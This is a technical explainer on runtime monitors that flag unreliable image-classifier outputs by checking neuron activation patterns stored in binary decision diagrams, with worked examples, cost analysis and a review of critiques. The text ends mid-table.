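# Monitoring neural networks with binary activation patterns stored in decision diagrams

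## Classifiers, activation patterns and runtime warnings

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the 43 signs in a German traffic-sign dataset. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which give an answer for any input of the right size, including pictures that belong to none of their classes. A runtime monitor is a second, simpler program that runs alongside the network while it is in use, checks each answer, and raises a warning when there are grounds to distrust it. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) proposed one in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. For each class, their monitor records which combinations of neurons in one layer were on for the training images, and it warns when a new image produces a combination that is not on record. It keeps these combinations in a binary decision diagram,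 a graph that stores large sets of bit strings compactly.

### How a network reaches an answer

A neural network is a chain of functions, called layers. The first layer takes the pixel values as a list of numbers and turns them into another list, the second layer does the same with that result, and so on to the end. Each number in a layer's output comes from one neuron. The neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

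ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A sum of 2.3 stays unchanged, and a sum of −0.8 becomes 0. Training adjusts the weights until the network correctly classifies most of a large set of labelled images, called the training data. The weights then stay fixed, and building a monitor does not change them.

The last layer has one neuron per class. If its outputs for an input x are v₁, …, v_C, the network's decision is the class with the largest output:

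dec(x) = argmax (v₁, …, v_C)

A classifier chooses the class with the largest output, so it always gives an answer. Most classifiers also convert their outputs into probabilities with a formula called softmax. Relying on a low top probability as the alarm is risky, because a network can assign a high probability to an input that belongs to none of its classes. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then fed in 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of these pictures, the network returned a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

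A car cannot check its classifier's answer directly on the road, because nobody has labelled the camera frame. Counting errors is easy during development, when every test image has a human-supplied label, but a car that had trustworthy labels while driving would not need the classifier. Runtime checks on other software rarely face this problem, because a program can usually measure the quantity it has to check, such as speed or pressure. For perception, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan list four indirect methods: comparing the answer with another sensor, testing it against knowledge such as Newton's laws, checking it for consistency over time, and examining how the network arrived at it. The first three work for any perception software. Monitoring activation patterns is an example of the fourth, which is specific to neural networks.

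### Where the method came from

Chih-Hong Cheng, Georg Nührenberg and Hirotoshi Yasuoka invented the method. Cheng and Nührenberg worked at fortiss, a research institute of the Free State of Bavaria, and Yasuoka worked at the car-parts maker DENSO. They released the paper in 2018. According to fortiss's publication list for Nührenberg, it appeared in the proceedings of Design, Automation & Test in Europe (DATE), a conference held in Florence in March 2019.

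Cheng and colleagues designed their monitor for perception in highly automated driving. In the paper's opening illustration, the network classifies a scooter as a car, but its activation pattern matches none of those recorded for cars, so the monitor issues a warning. They proposed two uses for such warnings. Within the vehicle, the component that merges data from different sensors could give that classification less weight. Over a longer period, if unseen patterns become frequent across a fleet, developers learn that the data on the road have drifted away from the training data and that the network may need an update. The monitor can be much less accurate for this second use, since a clear rise in the rate of warnings is informative even if many single warnings are mistaken. Developers can also store the flagged images, label them later and retrain on them, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues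 (2024) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*.

### The activation pattern

Take one layer with d neurons and ReLU activation, the monitored layer. For an input x, let its outputs be v₁, …, v_d. Cheng and colleagues turn each output into a bit:

p(v) = 1 if v > 0, and p(v) = 0 otherwise

The activation pattern of x is the string of these bits:

pat(x) = (p(v₁), …, p(v_d))

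If four neurons output 1.9, 0.6, 0 and 0, their pattern is 1100. A neuron is on if its bit is 1 and off if its bit is 0. The pattern doesn't show how large the positive outputs are, so 0.2, 3.0, 0 and 0 also give 1100.

Zero is a natural threshold because the ReLU already turns every negative input into zero. An output of zero adds nothing to the weighted sums in the next layer, so the pattern records which neurons contributed to that layer. The inventors interpret each neuron as a detector for some feature of the image, and the pattern as a list of features present and absent. This interpretation is an intuition, and the definition of the pattern doesn't depend on it.

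*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) instead gives each neuron its own threshold, for instance the average of its values on the training data. This could help with a neuron that is positive for almost every image, whose bit would otherwise hardly ever change. The paper also allows several thresholds per neuron, so that two bits place its value in one of four intervals (00, 01, 10 or 11). Monitors of this family measure similarity by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two bit strings differ. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan point out that this distance no longer has a physical meaning when each neuron has two bits. For example, the neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are further apart, differ in one.

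### Recording and looking up

Building the monitor starts once training has finished. Cheng and colleagues create an empty set of patterns for each class and run all the training images through the network a second time. For each image they compare the network's decision with the label. If the two agree, they add the image's pattern to the set for that class; if they disagree, they leave the image out. The stored set for class c is therefore

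Z_c = { pat(x) : x is a training image with label c, and dec(x) = c }

The paper calls this set the "comfort zone", and it may also contain patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of the recorded ones.

In a small invented example, the monitored layer has four neurons, the class is "car", and five training images have that label.

| Training image | Neuron outputs | Pattern | Network's decision | Effect on the stored set for "car" |
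|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 0.6, 0, 0 | 1100 | car | adds 1100 |
| B | 2.4, 1.1, 0, 0.3 | 1101 | car | adds 1101 |
| C | 0, 0.9, 0, 1.7 | 0101 | car | adds 0101 |
| D | 0.2, 3.0, 0, 0 | 1100 | car | none, 1100 is already there |
| E | 0, 0, 1.4, 0.5 | 0011 | truck | none, the decision is wrong |

The stored set for "car" is {1100, 1101, 0101}, three of the sixteen possible four-bit patterns. Image E does not go into the set for "truck" either, because its label is "car".

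At runtime the network classifies a new image as usual, and the monitor checks whether the monitored layer's pattern is in the set stored for the predicted class. It uses the predicted class because the true one is unknown. Suppose the layer outputs 0.8, 2.2, 0 and 0.1 for a new image, and the network predicts "car". The pattern is 1101, which is in the set for "car", so the monitor accepts the prediction. For a second image the layer outputs 0, 1.3, 0 and 0, and the network again predicts "car". This pattern is 0100, which is not in the set, so the monitor raises a warning.

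Each individual bit value in the rejected image's pattern had occurred in training. Image C also had the first neuron off, and images A and D also had the fourth neuron off. But the two neurons were never off together in training, because every recorded car had at least one of the two corresponding features. A monitor that checked each neuron separately would have accepted the image. However, 0100 differs from 1100 in only one bit, and a practitioner may well consider this difference too small to justify an alarm. The full method includes a tolerance for such cases.

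Leaving out the misclassified training images affects what the monitor accepts. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) credits the founding paper with this idea and tests it on another monitor, Outside-the-Box, which stores ranges of neuron values instead of bits. The network misclassified only 127 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but these were often outliers that stretched the accepted ranges. Across 54 test scenarios on three datasets, leaving such images out raised the average share of errors that the monitor caught from 0.75 to 0.77, while the share of correct warnings stayed at 0.68 to two decimals. The gain is small but statistically clear. It may differ in size for bit patterns, because one odd image adds a single pattern to the set instead of stretching a whole range.

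### Why the monitored layer sits near the output

A monitor could record patterns from any ReLU layer, or from all of them. Cheng and colleagues choose a layer close to the output, reasoning that neurons there generally represent high-level features such as parts of objects, while earlier layers respond to finer detail. In their digit network, the monitored layer has 40 neurons and comes directly before the ten output neurons. Cheng also argues against monitoring the image itself, because raw pixels vary too much for any compact set to describe them.

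The best support for this choice comes from a study unrelated to monitoring. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) measured how often training images share an activation pattern. They used a redundancy ratio, (n − m)/n, where n is the number of images and m is the number of distinct patterns among them. For images A to D above, the ratio is (4 − 3)/4, or 0.25. A ratio of 0 means that every image has a different pattern.

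In fully connected networks with five hidden layers of 40 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio was almost always 0 for the first layer and rose gradually towards the output. If each training image has its own pattern, a new image will almost certainly have a new pattern too, and the monitor would warn about nearly everything. In later layers, images of the same kind begin to share patterns, so a new image is more likely to match a stored one. In the same experiment, the patterns of the last layer alone identified the class about as well as those of the whole network, so monitoring later layers loses little information about the class. It may lose other information, because an odd input is more likely to end up with a familiar pattern once the earlier layers have discarded what made it odd.

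None of this shows which layer is best to monitor in a given network. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan concede that most methods of this type are generic and do not specify a layer.

### Why an unseen pattern might mean something

A monitor warns about unseen patterns because the weights after the monitored layer adapted to the combinations of features that the training images produced. When one of those combinations recurs, the network repeats a step that it got right at least once. A new combination requires the later weights to extrapolate, and no example shows that they do so correctly. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan treat an unseen pattern as a reason to suspect either that the developers collected too little data or that the input is unlike the data they meant to cover.

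A layer of d neurons allows 2^d patterns, which is 16 for four neurons and about 1.1 trillion for the 40 in the digit network. MNIST has 60,000 training images, roughly 6,000 per digit, so the recorded patterns for one digit make up at most about one in 180 million of the possible ones. If ordinary images were spread evenly over the possible patterns, practically every new image would trigger a warning, making the warnings useless. The monitor can work only if images of the same class repeatedly produce a small number of patterns.

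A theoretical result seems at first to promise just that. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, study the patterns of all neurons in a network at once. Each pattern that actually occurs corresponds to a region of the input space, and inside one region the network computes a single linear function. The largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number is far smaller. For a network with N neurons and n input values, under conditions that keep its gradients and constants well behaved, the expected number of regions per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most

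(T·N)^n / n! if N ≥ n, and 2^N if N ≤ n

where T is a constant that does not grow with depth as such. The average is over random weights, as in a network before training, and the theorem carries over to later stages only as long as the conditions continue to hold. To see what happens in practice they counted regions. They took a network with three layers of 32 neurons, 96 in all, trained it on MNIST, and followed straight lines through the input space that passed through the origin and a digit image. The theory predicts about 96 regions along such a line, and the count stayed close to that throughout training. It rose only slightly when they scrambled some of the labels and forced the network to memorise them.

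This supports the monitor less than the paper's title suggests. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and for any network with fewer neurons than that, the bound is 2^N, which rules out nothing. The experimental counts come from lines and flat two-dimensional slices, which can pass through relatively few regions. In a network with one hidden layer, for example, a line crosses each neuron's boundary at most once, so 96 neurons give at most 97 regions. The theorem also counts regions for the whole network, whether or not any real image falls into them, while the monitor depends on how real images are distributed over the patterns of a single layer. Convolutional networks are not covered either; Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for those but had not verified the details.

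*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) repeats the observation that networks in practice learn functions with far fewer regions than the theoretical limit. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) analyses networks with one hidden layer and counts the patterns that a data sample occupies. It finds that after training this number can be much lower than the expected count from Hanin and Rolnick.

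He and colleagues found that, in nearly every well-trained network they examined on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, almost every training image had its own pattern across the whole network. This is compatible with Hanin and Rolnick's finding of few patterns, because the number of patterns can be tiny compared with 2^N and still be far larger than the number of training images. Having few patterns in Hanin and Rolnick's sense is therefore not enough to make a lookup table useful. The monitor's usefulness depends on the concentration that He and colleagues saw towards the output, and ultimately on how often the monitor warns about ordinary images it has not seen before.

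He and colleagues also found that very unusual inputs can share the same few activation patterns. When they fed random noise to networks trained on MNIST, the redundancy ratio rose above 0.8, so there was less than one distinct pattern for every five noise images. If one of those few patterns is in a stored set, the monitor will accept a good deal of noise.

Even when a warning is justified, its cause may be unclear. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe that signals from inside a network mix information about the input with information about how the network interpreted it. The image may be unusual, or the network may have misinterpreted an ordinary one. They therefore argue that researchers should judge monitors of this type by whether they catch wrong answers.

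### Counting errors and warnings

A misclassification is an input for which the network's decision differs from the true class. A novel input comes from a class or a condition that is absent from the training data. An input can be both, or only one. If the class is new, the network must be wrong, because it can only choose among the classes it was trained on. Ferreira and colleagues use the word novelty only for this case, and give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a system whose training classes include no dogs. If only the condition is new, such as fog or unusual brightness, the network may still be right. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images by a factor of two, accuracy fell from about 94% to about 80%. A novelty detector might reject these images even though the network classifies most of them correctly.

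Networks also fail on ordinary images. Guérin and colleagues simulated an ideal detector that flags every image from an unknown class and no others. In more than half of 18 experiments, it still missed over 7% of the network's errors. A monitor can therefore score very well at detecting novel inputs and still miss a fair number of errors.

Three further terms describe how a monitor performs against misclassification. A false alarm is a warning on an input that the network handles correctly. Warning precision is the share of warnings that fall on misclassified inputs. The catch rate is the share of all misclassified inputs that trigger a warning; most of the literature calls it recall. Suppose a network processes 1,000 images and gets 30 of them wrong, and the monitor warns 50 times:

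| | Misclassified | Correctly classified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| No warning | 15 | 935 | 950 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Of the 50 warnings, 15 are for misclassified images, so the warning precision is 30%. There are 30 misclassified images in total, so the catch rate is 50%. The other 35 warnings are false alarms, raised on 3.6% of the 970 correctly classified images.

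The monitor in the table, with a precision of 30%, does ten times better on both measures than a monitor that picks its 50 images at random. On average, 3% of the random monitor's warnings would be correct, because 3% of all images are misclassified, and it would catch 5% of the errors. Either measure alone can make a monitor look better than it is, because one can rise while the other falls. A stricter monitor that warned only six times, with three of the warnings on misclassified images, would raise its precision to 50%, but its catch rate would fall to 10%.

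The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on the use. A steady 3.6% does little harm when developers follow the weekly rate of warnings, but it would be a serious nuisance in a moving car. Cheng ran monitors of this family on a laboratory race track and found that changes as slight as the lighting over a day could set them off. Cheng describes a false-alarm rate of 1% as too high for autonomous driving. For a camera system that processes ten images per second, that rate means an average of one false alarm every ten seconds.

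## How a binary decision diagram stores the patterns

The stored set for a single class may contain thousands of recorded patterns, and many more once the monitor tolerates small differences. Cheng and colleagues store each set in a binary decision diagram (BDD), a data structure best known from digital circuit design. C. Y. Lee introduced such diagrams in 1959, and Sheldon Akers popularised them in 1978. Randal Bryant introduced the modern form in 1986 in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*. He fixed the order in which a diagram may test its bits and gave algorithms for combining diagrams directly.

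### From a set of patterns to a graph

A set of bit strings is equivalent to a function that returns 1 for every string in the set and 0 for every other string. Write x₁ to x₄ for the four bits in the running example. The stored set for "car", {1100, 1101, 0101}, then corresponds to

f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = x₂ AND NOT x₃ AND (x₁ OR x₄)

In every recorded car, the second neuron was on, the third was off, and at least one of the other two was on.

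A BDD represents such a function as a graph with two kinds of node. A decision node tests one bit and has two arrows leading out of it, one to follow if the bit is 0 and one to follow if it is 1. A terminal ends the path and gives the result. There are only two terminals, 0 and 1, which for the monitor mean "reject" and "accept". Every lookup starts at the same decision node, the root. If a node v tests bit xᵢ and its arrows lead to the nodes low(v) and high(v), the function that v represents is

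f_v = (NOT xᵢ AND f_low(v)) OR (xᵢ AND f_high(v))

Bryant's diagrams are ordered and reduced. Ordered means that all paths test the bits in the same sequence, although a path may skip some of them. Reduced means that two rules no longer find anything to remove:

- If two nodes test the same bit and their arrows lead to the same places, the rule merges them into one node.
- If both arrows of a node lead to the same place, its test is redundant, and the rule deletes the node and connects its predecessors directly to that place.

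To see the rules at work, start from a complete decision tree for the running example, which tests x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ in turn. It has 15 decision nodes and ends in 16 leaves, one per possible pattern. Merging the leaves leaves two terminals. Seven of the eight tests of x₄ then turn out to be redundant. Six of them lead to "reject" either way, and the seventh, which follows the bits 110, leads to "accept" either way. Once these are gone, two of the four tests of x₃ become redundant as well. Six decision nodes remain:

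| Node | Bit tested | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (root) | x₁ | go to b | go to c |
| b | x₂ | reject | go to d |
| c | x₂ | reject | go to e |
| d | x₃ | go to f | reject |
| e | x₃ | accept | reject |
| f | x₄ | reject | accept |

For the pattern 1101, the lookup goes from a to c to e and ends at "accept" without reading the fourth bit. For 0100, the pattern that triggered a warning in the earlier example, it goes from a to b to d to f and ends at "reject". Each path visits at most one node per bit, so a lookup never takes more steps than the pattern has bits, which is 40 in the digit network. This limit stays the same however many patterns are recorded.

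The test after 110 was deleted because the fourth bit is free, meaning it may be either 0 or 1. The patterns 1100 and 1101 can be written as the single entry 110-, with a dash for the free bit. A free bit doubles the number of entries in a list of patterns but saves a node in a BDD.

Bryant proved that for a given order of the bits, each function has exactly one reduced diagram, and that this diagram has fewer nodes than any other ordered diagram for the same function. Such a unique representation is called canonical. The monitor's finished diagram therefore does not depend on the sequence in which the training images arrive. Developers who retrain a network can also check whether a class's stored set has changed by comparing the old and new diagrams, if they kept the same bit order.

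### The order of the bits

The six nodes in the table result from testing the bits in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄. With the order x₂, x₃, x₁, x₄, four nodes are enough:

| Node | Bit tested | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (root) | x₂ | reject | go to q |
| q | x₃ | go to r | reject |
| r | x₁ | go to s | accept |
| s | x₄ | reject | accept |

No order can do better, because the function depends on all four bits and needs at least one node for each.

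Bryant explains the difference by imagining a processor that reads the bits one at a time and has to store whatever still matters for the answer. In the first order, it reads x₁ first but has to store the value until it reaches x₄. A BDD can only keep track of a value by using different nodes for different values, so the first diagram contains the tests of x₂ and x₃ twice. In the second order, the processor settles x₂ and x₃ first and has nothing to store from them. The order x₁, x₄, x₂, x₃ also gives four nodes, because the unreduced tree contains three identical copies of the tests of x₂ and x₃ that can still lead to "accept", and the merging rule combines them into one.

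With more bits, the order can change the diagram's size much more. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, considers a function of n pairs of bits that returns 1 if both bits of at least one pair are 1. If the order keeps the two bits of each pair together, the diagram has 2n decision nodes. If all the first bits come before all the second bits, it has 2(2ⁿ − 1). For 20 pairs, the first order gives 40 nodes and the second gives 2,097,150. For some functions, no order keeps the diagram small. The standard example is integer multiplication, where the diagrams for some bits of the product grow exponentially whatever the order.

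Finding the best variable order is NP-complete in general, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan note, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. In practice, people use heuristics that look for a good order but may not find the best one. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan suggest applying one before deploying the monitor, to save memory in the vehicle. A poor order makes the diagram larger but doesn't change the monitor's output.

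### Building the diagram

Each class starts with an empty set, represented by a diagram consisting only of the terminal "reject". To record a pattern, the program encodes it as a small diagram and adds that to the class's diagram.

The diagram for a single pattern is a chain of d decision nodes. At each node, the arrow for the pattern's own bit leads to the next node, or to "accept" if the node is the last one. The other arrow leads to "reject".

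The program adds the pattern by taking the union of two sets, which means combining their functions with OR. Bryant's Apply algorithm does this by going through both diagrams at once, starting at the roots. It takes the earliest bit that either current node tests, computes the result for 0 and then for 1, and creates a node whose arrows lead to these two results. When it reaches a terminal in both diagrams, it combines the two values directly. The program keeps one table of the node pairs it has handled, to avoid repeating work, and another of the nodes it has created, so that the resulting diagram is reduced.

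In the running example, the chains for 1100 and 1101 have four nodes each and differ only at x₄. In their union, both values of x₄ lead to "accept", so the x₄ node is removed and three nodes remain. Adding 0101 brings the diagram to the six nodes in the first table.

Combining two diagrams with m₁ and m₂ nodes involves at most m₁ × m₂ pairs of nodes, and this product limits both the running time and the size of the result. Adding one pattern usually takes much less work. Away from the pattern's own path, its chain has already reached "reject", and combining "reject" with any part of the other diagram by OR leaves that part unchanged. A program that uses this shortcut rebuilds only the nodes along one path, at most d of them. A program without it is still correct but may copy much of the diagram for every training image, which can make it far slower.

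The third operation makes a bit free. It is called existential quantification, because the new set contains every pattern that would be in the old set for at least one value of that bit. In a formula, with f|xⱼ=0 for the function f after fixing xⱼ at 0,

∃xⱼ f = f|xⱼ=0 OR f|xⱼ=1

To free a bit, the program fixes it at 0 and at 1 and takes the union of the two results. It fixes a bit in a BDD by bypassing every node that tests it. Bryant gives a time limit proportional to m² for a diagram with m nodes. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the operation with a set containing only 001. Freeing the first, second or third bit produces -01, 0-1 or 00-, where the dash stands for either value. Each result contains the original pattern and the one that differs from it in the freed bit. The monitor uses this operation to extend a set to patterns within a chosen Hamming distance.

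Applying the operation to x₄ in the running example gives x₂ AND NOT x₃, or -10-. This adds 0100 to the set, which grows from three patterns to four, but the diagram shrinks from six nodes to two. The number of patterns in a set is thus a poor guide to the size of its diagram, and adding patterns can save memory.

Counting the patterns in a finished diagram is also quick, because a program visits each node only once. It computes each node's share, the fraction of patterns reaching that node that end at "accept". "Accept" has a share of 1, "reject" has a share of 0, and each decision node has the average of the shares at the ends of its two arrows. In the six-node diagram, e and f have a share of 1/2, c and d have 1/4, and b has 1/8. The root has the average of 1/8 and 1/4, which is 3/16, matching the three patterns in the set out of sixteen possible. For a layer of 40 neurons, the same calculation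 gives the fraction of the 1.1 trillion possible patterns that the monitor would accept, without listing any of them.

### How large the diagram can get

A diagram can in principle have exponentially many nodes, but a set with few patterns cannot produce one that large. To reach a node that tests the i-th bit in the order, a lookup has read at most i − 1 bits. If no recorded pattern begins with the values in those positions, the answer is already "reject" and no further node is necessary. Every node at this level must therefore belong to the beginning of at least one recorded pattern. Two different nodes cannot share a beginning, because the same bits always lead to the same node. The n patterns have at most n different beginnings, so each level has at most n nodes, and the d levels together have at most

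n × d decision nodes

For the running example, the limit is 3 × 4 = 12 nodes, and the actual diagrams have six and four nodes. For one MNIST digit, with about 6,000 training images and 40 monitored neurons, the limit is 240,000. The true maximum is lower because the first level can have only one node, and each later level at most twice as many as the one before. The first 13 levels therefore have at most 8,191 nodes in total, and the remaining 27 have at most 6,000 each, for a total of about 170,000. Repeated patterns and merging reduce the number further. Even 240,000 nodes would not have been remarkable in 1992, when Bryant wrote that people routinely generated over a million nodes on workstations.

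The limit holds for every order of the bits, so 6,000 recorded patterns are too few to need two million nodes. The function with 20 pairs can need that many only because it accepts more than 99% of all 40-bit strings.

This derivation does not show that the diagram takes less memory than a plain list. Listing 6,000 patterns of 40 bits takes 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes. The diagram has at most one node per bit of that list, but each node takes several bytes because it stores the number of its bit and two references to other nodes. If the recorded patterns have little in common, the diagram will be many times larger than the list. It is compact only if the patterns share much of their structure or have free bits.

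The calculation also applies only to the recorded patterns. If the monitor accepts patterns within some Hamming distance of them, n must include those too. The limit then rises steeply, although the diagram's actual size may stay well below it.

### The dispute over cost

Cheng and colleagues state that a lookup takes, in the worst case, time linear in the number of monitored neurons. They say BDDs are practical up to around 200 variables, or 200 monitored neurons, and propose monitoring only the most important neurons in wider layers. Their paper reports no running times or node counts. The limit of 200 is a rule of thumb from general experience with BDDs. By the n × d calculation, 6,000 recorded patterns of 200 bits need at most 1.2 million nodes, which is no reason to expect failure at that point. The rule makes more sense for sets that have been enlarged, because their node counts have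 no such modest bound.

The most detailed criticism comes from Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*. The ranges of neuron values that their own monitor stores form a box, or several boxes if they first sort the training data into clusters. For comparison, they also ran the monitor of Cheng and colleagues on MNIST, using the last hidden layer with its 40 neurons. They write that checking whether a pattern belongs to the set "reduces to satisfiability of a Boolean formula, which is expensive to decide", and they report the following times:

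| | Activation patterns | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Layers monitored | 1 | 4 |
| Building, 60,000 training images | 48 s | 8 s |
| Running, 10,000 test images | 17 s | 2 s |

Building the formula for a second network, whose last hidden layer has 84 neurons, used up all the memory on a machine with 8 GB.

At runtime, the monitor checks a pattern by following one path through the finished BDD, since the network has already produced the values of all the variables. It does not have to solve satisfiability, the problem of finding out whether any values of the variables make a formula true, which is hard for arbitrary formulas. Even that problem is trivial for a reduced BDD, because the only unsatisfiable diagram is the single terminal "reject".

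The measured 17 seconds for 10,000 images works out to 1.7 milliseconds per image, but following at most 40 arrows should take well under a tenth of a millisecond, even in a slow programming language. Most of the time probably went into something else, perhaps building a new formula for each image and combining it with the stored one. That would fit the description of the lookup as a satisfiability problem, but Henzinger and colleagues do not describe the procedure in enough detail to confirm it. They do not name the BDD package they used or the Hamming distance they allowed. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists their code, *outside-the-box*, as written in Python, and the README reproduced there does not mention a BDD package either.

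The choice of BDD package could greatly affect speed. Cheng and colleagues used dd, which is available on GitHub. It includes an implementation written entirely in Python and a nearly identical interface to CUDD, an established BDD library written in C. CUDD is generally much faster, and a program can switch between the two with few changes. Cheng and colleagues do not specify which they used.

A time of 1.7 milliseconds would hardly rule the method out, since it is less than 2% of the time available for each image at ten images per second. The 8 seconds for building the boxes do not include clustering the training data, which Henzinger and colleagues list separately at an average of 158.8 seconds for MNIST. With clustering, preparing the box monitor took about 166 seconds, more than three times as long as the 48 seconds for the activation patterns. Clustering is optional, but they found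 that it could improve precision substantially. The boxes also covered four layers, while the activation patterns covered one. Both monitors need this preparation only once, before deployment.

The memory failure at 84 neurons is harder to explain. Henzinger and colleagues used this network for CIFAR-10 and for the German traffic signs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the diagrams for all ten classes together have at most 50,000 × 84, or 4.2 million nodes, before any enlargement. These would fill 8 GB only if each node took about 1,900 bytes. A node typically takes a few dozen bytes in a C library and perhaps a few hundred in Python, so the recorded patterns alone should have fit in memory. Intermediate results may have used up the memory, or the program may have built one huge formula before turning it into a diagram.

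Enlargement is another possible cause. Each 84-bit pattern has 84 neighbours that differ from it in one bit. If the monitor accepts these as well, the limit rises from 4.2 million to 357 million nodes, which would not fit into 8 GB even at 24 bytes each. Merging may keep the actual number far lower, but only an experiment can show by how much. Cheng and colleagues did not run that experiment either. Their own network had 84 neurons in the monitored layer, but they used only a quarter of them and built the monitor for a single class, the stop sign. The failure that Henzinger and colleagues report therefore does not contradict any result in the founding paper.

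Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) judge the method more harshly in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, writing that it has "significant efficiency issues that make the approach unscalable to any modern DNN architecture" (DNN stands for deep neural network). They make this claim in a single sentence of their review of earlier work and don't support it with any measurement of a BDD. Their table of processing times covers 16 detectors, but not the decision-diagram monitor.

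They nevertheless have a point about wide layers. The VGG-16 network in their illustration has two hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each, about twenty times the limit that Cheng and colleagues themselves gave. For 50,000 patterns of that length, the n × d upper bound is about 205 million nodes, while a plain array of the same bits takes 25.6 megabytes. Olber and colleagues store such an array and compare each new pattern with all its rows in parallel on a graphics processor. BDDs are poorly suited to this hardware because each lookup step depends on the one before. Reading only some of the neurons would make a diagram feasible again, but the monitor would no longer cover the whole layer.

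As critics say, building the diagram can take a lot of computation, at least for wide layers and possibly for enlarged sets of moderate-width patterns. But looking up a pattern in a finished diagram is not slow.

### Two alternatives to the BDD

A zero-suppressed decision diagram replaces one of a BDD's two reduction rules. It deletes a node if the arrow for the value 1 leads to "reject", rather than if both arrows lead to the same place. A skipped bit must therefore be 0, whereas in a BDD it is free. With the order x₁ to x₄, the running example needs five nodes instead of six. The diagram omits both tests of x₃, which is off in every recorded car, but needs a test of x₄ for the free bit in 110-. The number of nodes cannot exceed the total number of ones in the recorded patterns. If a quarter of the neurons are on in a typical image, the limit is about a quarter of n × d. Such a diagram suits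 layers where most neurons are off, as long as the set has few free bits.

A hash set is simpler than either diagram. It stores each whole pattern in a table, at a position that the program calculates from the pattern's bits. To look up a new pattern, the program repeats the calculation and checks that position. A lookup takes about the same time however many patterns the table contains, and the table uses about as much memory as a plain list. A hash set is probably the better choice for storing the patterns exactly as recorded, because most programming languages include one and it has no bit order to optimise.

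The advantage of a BDD over a hash set is that it stores patterns with free bits compactly. A hash set needs a separate entry for every combination of the free bits' values, so twenty free bits turn one pattern into 1,048,576 entries, while the BDD for that pattern has twenty fewer nodes than if those bits were fixed. This matters only when different patterns have different free bits, because a program can leave out bits that are free in every pattern before it does the calculation. For small Hamming distances, a hash set can also avoid the extra entries. To accept every 40-bit pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most one bit, the program can look up the new pattern and its 40 one-bit variants in the unchanged hash set, which takes 41 lookups per image.

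## Accepting patterns within a set Hamming distance

In the running example, the monitor warns about 0100 even though this pattern differs from two of the recorded patterns, 1100 and 0101, by a single bit. Cheng and colleagues allow for such small differences with a tolerance γ, the largest number of bits by which a pattern may differ from a recorded one and still be accepted. At γ = 0, the monitor accepts only the recorded patterns. As γ increases, it accepts more patterns, until it accepts all of them and never warns.

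### Growing the stored set one bit at a time

Let Z_c^0 be the set of recorded patterns for class c, and let H(p, p′) be the Hamming distance between two patterns. Cheng and colleagues define the stored set at each higher tolerance from the one below it:

Z_c^γ = Z_c^(γ−1) ∪ { p ∈ {0,1}^d : H(p, p′) = 1 for some p′ in Z_c^(γ−1) }

Each round keeps the existing patterns and adds every pattern that differs from one of them by one bit. After γ rounds, the set contains exactly the patterns within Hamming distance γ of at least one recorded pattern, because each round allows one more bit to change. In Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan's formulation, the monitor rejects a pattern only if its distance to every recorded pattern exceeds γ.

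The algorithm carries out one round as follows:

1. Start with an empty new set.
2. For each bit from 1 to d, free that bit in the old set (the existential quantification described earlier) and add the result to the new set by union.
3. Replace the old set with the new one.

The program repeats this γ times. Although the definition adds the old set separately, the program doesn't need to. Freeing a bit keeps every pattern in the set and adds a copy of each with that bit flipped, so each of the d results already contains the old set.

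Every quantification in a round must start from the set as it was at the start of the round. If a program instead freed the second bit in a set where it had just freed the first, both bits would be free together. By the end of the round all d bits would be free, and the monitor would accept every pattern. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same enlargement for a related purpose and avoids this error by copying the set at the start of each round.

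Each class requires γ·d quantifications and γ·d unions, where d is the number of monitored neurons. The digit network, with 40 neurons, ten classes and γ = 2, requires 800 of each. The stop-sign monitor, with 21 neurons and γ up to 3, requires at most 63 of each. The number of operations doesn't depend on the number of training images, but each operation takes longer on a larger diagram.

In the running example, the recorded set is {1100, 1101, 0101}. The first round gives:

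| Bit freed | Result | Patterns not in the old set |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | -100, -101 | 0100 |
| x₂ | 1-00, 1-01, 0-01 | 1000, 1001, 0001 |
| x₃ | 11-0, 11-1, 01-1 | 1110, 1111, 0111 |
| x₄ | 110-, 010- | 0100 |

The union contains the three old patterns and seven new ones. A second round adds 0000, 0011, 0110, 1010 and 1011.

| Tolerance | Patterns accepted, out of 16 | Decision nodes, order x₁ to x₄ |
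|---|---|---|
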